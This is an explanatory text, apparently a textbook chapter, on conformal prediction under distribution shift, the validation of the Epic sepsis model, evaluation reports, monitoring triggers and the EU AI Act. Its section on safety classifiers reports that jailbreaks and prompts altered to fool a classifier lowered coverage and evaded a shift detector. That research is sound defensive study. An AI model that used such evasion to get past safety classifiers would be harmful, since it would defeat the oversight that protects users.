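The 90% coverage guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets and over cases. With 99 scores, the coverage from one calibration set typically differs from 90% by about three percentage points. If a tenth of the images are taken at night, a threshold that covers 95% of day images and 45% of night images has 90% coverage overall. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, cite proofs that, for continuous inputs, no method can guarantee 90% coverage for every individual input, whatever the population, without giving ranges too wide to be useful.

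After a shift, the new scores may be distributed differently from the old ones. If 25% of new patients have errors above three days, the hospital's coverage is 75% instead of 90%. People can't detect this drop from the width of the ranges, which is still three days on either side of the prediction.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested how a shift in the data affects prediction ranges, using 1,503 measurements of the noise made by sections of aircraft wing. Over 5,000 random divisions of the unchanged data, ranges designed to contain the right answer 90% of the time did so 90.2% of the time. When the researchers sampled the test cases so that two of the five input features shifted, that figure fell to 82.2%, though the ranges were as wide as before.

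### Repairing coverage with weights

Tibshirani and colleagues correct for covariate shift with the density ratio, the same weight that corrects a test score for a changed mix of inputs. They weight each calibration score by this ratio and choose the threshold from the weighted scores. They also weight the new case, giving it an infinite score because its real score is unknown.

In the day and night example, coverage drops to 70% when half the images were taken at night. Weighting raises the threshold until the scores above it account for only 10% of the total weight. The prediction sets might then miss the correct label for 1% of day images and 19% of night images, which restores 90% coverage overall but makes the sets larger for both.

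This repair needs no labels from the new population but, like reweighting a test, it cannot correct for concept shift or for kinds of input missing from the old data. Developers must also know the density ratio or estimate it accurately from unlabelled new inputs.

A domain classifier can estimate the ratio. If it gives an input a probability p of coming from the new data, that input's weight is proportional to p/(1 − p).

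On the wing data, coverage was 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. The test was favourable because the data had only five features and the simulated shift had exactly the form that one of the two domain classifiers assumes. The other classifier, a random forest, sometimes gave a probability of exactly 1 and therefore an infinite weight, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Coverage also varied more between trials than it did on unchanged data, because weighting reduces the effective sample size.

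A very unusual new input can have more than 10% of the total weight by itself. The threshold then becomes infinite, so the set contains every answer, which is unhelpful but does not give false confidence.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the approach to label shift, where the weights depend on how the frequency of each label has changed.

### Adjusting the threshold as labels arrive

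Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, avoid estimating the density ratio by learning from past mistakes. After each prediction, they observe the right answer and update the error level α_t used to choose the next threshold:

α_(t+1) = α_t + γ(α − err_t)

Here α is the target miss rate, err_t is 1 if the last set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the method reacts. The paper uses γ = 0.005. With a 10% target, each miss lowers α_t by 0.45 percentage points, which makes the next set larger. Each success raises α_t by 0.05 points, so nine successes offset one miss. If a shift causes 25 misses in 100 cases, α_t falls by 7.5 points, for example from 10% to 2.5%.

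The method works for any kind of shift, including concept shift. Gibbs and Candès prove that after T cases, with α_t starting at α = 10%, the miss rate differs from 10% by at most

(0.9 + γ)/(Tγ) = 181/T

The limit is 18 points after 1,000 cases and 1.8 points after 10,000, so the guarantee means little early on. As *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out, it is also weaker than the ordinary guarantee because it applies only to average coverage over the whole stream. A long run of misses during a crisis can be offset later by sets that are larger than necessary. A larger γ shortens the delay but makes the size of the sets fluctuate more.

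Gibbs and Candès tested the adaptive method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, measuring coverage over periods of about two years. Prediction sets with a fixed α failed to cover the volatility of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. With the adaptive method, coverage stayed within the range expected from chance. They show detailed results for four stocks, which they chose because the fixed method clearly failed on them, but report that the adaptive method did well on all 12.

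Stock prices suit this method because the right answer is known the next day. A lender that waits years to learn whether a borrower repays would adjust its prediction sets far too late. Knowing the outcome only for some cases, such as patients who return with complications, would also skew the adjustment.

### Shift detection and conformal sets for safety classifiers

Safety classifiers rarely get labels straight away, so Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, proposes running a shift detector on a classifier's scores and reweighting the conformal threshold when the detector signals a shift. Leong tested the detector and the reweighting separately, not as one running system.

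The study covered two small classifiers, DeBERTa and Text-Moderation, and two language models, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and ShieldGemma (9 billion). Each test stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five other sources. These were paraphrases of harmful requests, prompts in Singlish (a mixed form of English spoken in Singapore), long multi-part prompts, publicly known jailbreaks, and prompts with computer-generated endings designed to fool a classifier. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with the first 100 or 200.

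In 694 of 800 trials (86.8%), the detector raised its first alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without a change. With windows of 100 scores, the average delay was about 40 prompts. The false-alarm rate ranged from 2% to 9.5% across classifiers.

These alarms do not show that any classifier had become less accurate. Most of the changed prompts were harmful and all the earlier ones were harmless, so even a perfect classifier's scores would have changed sharply. The software also cut every text to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 long prompts. When Leong tested DeBERTa's detector on harmless prompts from a wider range of sources, its false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%.

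The detector did worst on prompts that fooled the classifier itself. Leong took 22 prompts that had been altered until DeBERTa rated them safe, and DeBERTa's detector missed them in 38 of 40 trials. Their scores resembled those of ordinary harmless prompts. With so few prompts, the result is only an illustration.

Leong set a target of 90% coverage for the conformal part. The table shows coverage on two kinds of changed prompts, before and after weighting.

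| Classifier | Unchanged prompts | Paraphrases, unweighted | Paraphrases, weighted | Jailbreaks, unweighted | Jailbreaks, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91.0% | 39.5% | 78.5% | 82.5% | 98.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88.0% | 36.5% | 37.0% | 79.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.0% | 17.5% | 19.0% | 54.0% | 56.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19.0% | 19.5% | 69.0% | 76.5% |

Weighting made a large difference only for DeBERTa. For the other three, the domain classifier separated old prompts from new ones perfectly, because it had hundreds or thousands of numbers per prompt and only a few hundred prompts. Every calibration case therefore got the same weight, the lowest the software allowed. Equal weights do not favour the old cases that most resemble the new ones, so the repair failed without an error message. The effective sample size was 300 out of 300, which would normally look like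 a good result.

A domain classifier can perfectly separate two groups of prompts even when there is no real difference between them. When Leong randomly divided unchanged prompts into two groups, a domain classifier using Text-Moderation's embeddings correctly classified 94% of its training examples but did no better than chance on others. Developers can catch this by testing the domain classifier on held-out prompts before using its weights.

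Compressing the embeddings to 32 numbers raised coverage on jailbreaks from about 55% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 128 numbers, coverage was again too low for both models. Leong did not test whether compression restores coverage on the other kinds of prompts.

Even the successful cases are weak evidence for weighting. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the changed prompts counted as harmful, so there were no harmful calibration scores to weight. Leong also gave each new prompt a fixed weight instead of its own density ratio, so the guarantee of Tibshirani and colleagues does not apply. With only two possible labels, a set that contains both is always correct but gives the user no information. Leong did not measure how often such sets occurred, so DeBERTa's 98.5% coverage on jailbreaks could come largely from sets that leave the decision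 to a person.

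## Stating what the tests support, and when to withdraw a model

Whoever tests a model still has to write down which uses the results support and what would make them stop using the model. The Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals have used, shows what can go wrong without this record. It warns of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Patients are more likely to survive sepsis if treatment starts early.

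### The developer's claim and the test at Michigan

The first sepsis model from Epic Systems, an electronic health record software company, uses a patient's record to calculate a risk score from 0 to 100 and updates it every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83.

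In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital, over 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019. The AUROC was 0.63, with a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.64, so random sampling error at Michigan cannot explain the gap between this result and the developer's reported performance. The hospital raised an alert at a score of 6 or more.

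| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. If they had re-examined patients every time the score passed the threshold, to find sepsis that would develop within the next four hours, they would have needed 109 examinations per case.

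The model also added little to what doctors were already doing. Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics in time, or about one in 38 of all flagged patients. In a statement that TechTarget published, Epic cites the same 183 in its defence, as patients the hospital might otherwise have missed. Epic also objects that the researchers chose a threshold that "casts a wide net" and left out the tuning a hospital should do before using the model.

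The objection about the threshold is weak. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold. A low threshold should also catch more cases, but the model still missed two thirds of them. The objection about tuning is more plausible, because Epic's second version, which hospitals train on their own patients, has done better.

### A different population or a different definition of sepsis

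Michigan's patients may have differed from those at Epic's three health systems, which would be distribution shift. But the two tests also used different definitions of sepsis. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used criteria closer to those of US health agencies. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, says that Epic's analysis isn't wrong but that its definition is imprecise. Changing the definition changes P(y | x), as concept shift does, even if the patients stay the same.

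Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) show in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* how much the timing of predictions matters. They tested one model at one hospital on 77,582 stays and varied only which predictions they counted.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases caught | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
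| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The hospital, the model and the definition of sepsis are the same in every row, so distribution shift cannot explain the differences. The model uses treatment orders as inputs, so its score can rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments.

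The lower figures in the table may somewhat understate the model's performance. Each patient's result is their highest score during the period counted. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while those without sepsis stayed for a median of 86 hours and so had far longer to reach a high score.

There is also good evidence that a model's performance depends on the population. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the first version of the Epic sepsis model at four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They used the same definition and procedure throughout, and the AUROC still ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes an earlier comparison in which the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer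 patients and more patients with several illnesses.

Either cause could therefore account for most or all of the gap between Epic's figures and 0.63. To separate them, researchers would have to score Epic's original patients under the Michigan definition and Michigan's patients under Epic's. The published figures cover each group only under its own definition, so it would be a mistake to attribute the whole gap to distribution shift.

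### The pause during the first COVID-19 wave

In April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, the Michigan hospital paused the sepsis alerts because nurses reported that there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted alerts at Michigan and at hospitals in three other health systems. Between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it, the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%.

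Part of that rise came from hospitals cancelling planned operations, which left patients who were sicker on average. If the only change had been that 3,525 low-risk patients stayed away, the share would have risen to 14% and daily alerts would have stayed at 953. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from patients with higher scores than before, and COVID-19 can produce some of the same signs as a bacterial infection.

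Distribution shift is therefore likely, but the study did not measure accuracy, so it does not show whether the extra alerts were wrong. Some may have been correct, because severe COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. Even correct alerts may have been unhelpful, because many hospitals had designed their response to an alert around bacterial sepsis.

### The revised model

Epic released its second version in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 health organisations still had the first version. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 patient visits after each of the four health systems had trained it on local data. For each system, they chose the threshold at which the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases in the analysis. The last column of the table shows that share recalculated with the excluded cases counted as missed.

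| Health system | AUROC | Threshold | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases excluded | Caught, counting excluded cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% | 42% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% | 51% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% | 54% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% | 48% |

The second version did better than the first at every site, and the AUROCs were broadly in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 Epic had reported. But most alerts were still false.

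The exclusions follow Epic's advice to ignore scores in the first hour until a blood count is available, because the scores vary too much. Patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count therefore had no usable score. Excluding them is reasonable when measuring how well the model ranks patients it can score. A hospital that wants to know how many of its sepsis cases the model will catch needs the figures in the last column.

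Staff could see the alerts during this study, and an alert could prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, both of which the definition of sepsis required. The alerts may therefore have affected the labels, but the effect was probably small because sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system. On the same 198,494 visits, the AUROC was 0.89 with the definition above, and 0.94 and 0.85 with two other common definitions.

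### What an evaluation report should state

A report should state the places, dates and kinds of patients or inputs in the test, and define the right answer precisely enough for someone else to apply the definition. If the model predicts an event, the report should also state which predictions count. Without that detail, readers could not tell whether 0.87 or 0.47 was the relevant figure for the first Epic model.

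Exclusions need a count, a reason and, where possible, the result with the excluded cases put back, as earlier with broken test items.

Overall results need a breakdown by subgroup, because they can be better than the results for the group with most of the cases. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, 68% of visits were by emergency patients who went home, and hardly any of them had sepsis. A model can easily rank these patients below the sick ones, which raises the overall AUROC to 0.89. The AUROC was 0.75 among patients admitted to hospital from the emergency department, who made up 74% of the sepsis cases.

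Each subgroup figure should come with an interval and the number of cases behind it. Among 1,397 obstetric admissions, the study gives an AUROC of 0.04 under one definition, with a 95% interval of 0.03 to 0.05. This result comes from a single woman with sepsis, though the narrow interval makes it look precise. The researchers calculated intervals by repeatedly resampling the data, and every resample that contained a case contained the same one, so the interval could not reflect how other women with sepsis would score.

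The report should list the shifts the evaluators tested and the ones they did not. Dutta and colleagues checked performance week by week and found no drift, but their data ran from mid-March to the end of August, so the check provides little evidence about performance in a winter with many flu patients.

The conditions of use should include the threshold, any local training, and what staff do after an alert. A threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases or raise many more false alarms than it expected. The report should also compare the model with current practice, since an alert helps little if doctors have already recognised the case.

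### Triggers for retesting and withdrawal

A trigger is an observation, chosen in advance, that obliges a named person to act. Some triggers need no labels, such as a limit on the share of patients who have an alert each day. Across the 24 hospitals, that share was between 8.5% and 9.6% in the nine weeks ending with the week of the first COVID-19 case. It then rose to 10.6%, 15.2% and 20.5% in successive weeks. A 12% limit would have triggered an investigation a week or two before Michigan's pause. That limit is easy to choose in hindsight, though, and a single hospital's figures would vary more than the total for 24.

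Like the shift alarms described earlier, an unusual number of alerts is a reason to look at cases, and a hospital should normally use the labels from those cases to decide whether to keep using the model. It may still pause the model before it has the labels if the pause would do little harm. The first Epic model had helped to identify few patients whom doctors were not already treating in time, so Michigan probably lost little by switching it off. If a model catches many cases nobody else would notice, the same number of false alarms might be worth tolerating during an investigation.

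Someone also needs the authority to act. In *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues recommend a governance committee whose members understand both the AI system and its clinical use. The committee would work with the developer on a checklist and regular monitoring.

Here is a short report for the day and night classifier, with invented details where the earlier example gave none. Suppose the operator needs at least 85% accuracy.

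| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Population tested | 10,000 independent images from one city's cameras, March to June, 10% of them taken at night |
| Right answer | The category chosen by at least two of three annotators |
| Overall accuracy | 91.5% (±0.6 points) |
| Exclusions | 120 files that would not open; accuracy is 90.4% if they count as errors |
| Subgroups | 9,000 day images: 95% (±0.5 points); 1,000 night images: 60% (±3 points) |
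| Shift tried | Half the images taken at night, by reweighting: 77.5% |
| Shifts not tried | Snow, fog, scratched lenses, other camera models |
| Conditions of use | The same camera model, with at most 25% night images |
| Retest if | Night images exceed 25% in any week, or the camera or its software changes |
| Withdraw if | The model is right on 320 or fewer of the 400 random images that staff label each month |

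With 25% night images, expected accuracy is about 86%. It would still be just above 85% if the true accuracies on day and night images were both at the bottom of their intervals. Staff can track the share of night images from the cameras' clocks, without labels.

The monthly sample covers changes that can't be detected from the time of day, such as a scratched lens. If the model's accuracy were exactly 85%, it would get 320 or fewer right answers in less than one month in 100. If half the images were taken at night, the sample would trigger withdrawal about 90% of the time. The operator could then keep the model for day images if the labelled sample showed that it still worked on them.

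### What NIST found about monitoring after release

In March 2026, NIST published AI 800-4, a report on monitoring AI systems in use. Its summary lists "detecting performance degradation and drift" among the barriers to monitoring, and leaves open how often to monitor and how to combine automated checks with human ones. Rao and colleagues found that, when checking whether a system still works as intended, practitioners worried less about what to measure than about which methods and tools to use. One workshop participant said it was unclear what to do once monitoring had found an anomaly, a gap that a trigger agreed in advance would fill.

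Drift is harder to confirm without ground truth, the right answers against which a model is checked. People often have to supply those answers, and the report lists another barrier, the difficulty of expanding human monitoring as fast as a system spreads. Participants asked how human labelling should work alongside AI models that grade outputs. Developers, hosts and users may each hold only part of the information, and privacy rules can prevent them from sharing it. In the sepsis studies, the answers were incomplete even after patients had gone home. The four-system study's definition of sepsis counted only patients who had received cultures and antibiotics, so it could not reveal cases that both doctors and the model had missed.

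Rao and colleagues gathered this evidence in three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme. Rao and colleagues also reviewed published work, starting with 23 papers and following citations and participants' suggestions until they had 87. This is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it doesn't measure how often deployed models drift or which detection methods work best. The report focuses on generative AI, though Rao and colleagues consider the ideas relevant to other kinds of model.

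### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will make parts of such a report compulsory for high-risk systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The data must also suit the people and setting the system will be used for. Developers must examine the data for biases and gaps, and manage how they collect, label and clean it. They must also consider their assumptions about what the data measure, such as, for a sepsis model, that a billing code means sepsis. The duty to avoid errors does not justify deleting correct but unusual cases, which representative data should include.

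Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. The instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within it or its surroundings, and the means of achieving this can include a backup plan. If the system continues to learn in use, developers must limit the risk that its biased outputs feed back into its training.

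These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and a year later for the rest, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts.

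Neither article sets a minimum accuracy, a sample size or a list of shifts to test. The Act leaves such details largely to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Under the Act, a system that follows one of these standards is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Whether 1,000 night images out of 10,000 are "sufficiently representative" would therefore depend on the intended use and on any standard that applies. Existing international standards may not settle such questions, because research cited by Rao and colleagues found that "AI system" has a different meaning in the ISO standards it assessed than in the Act.
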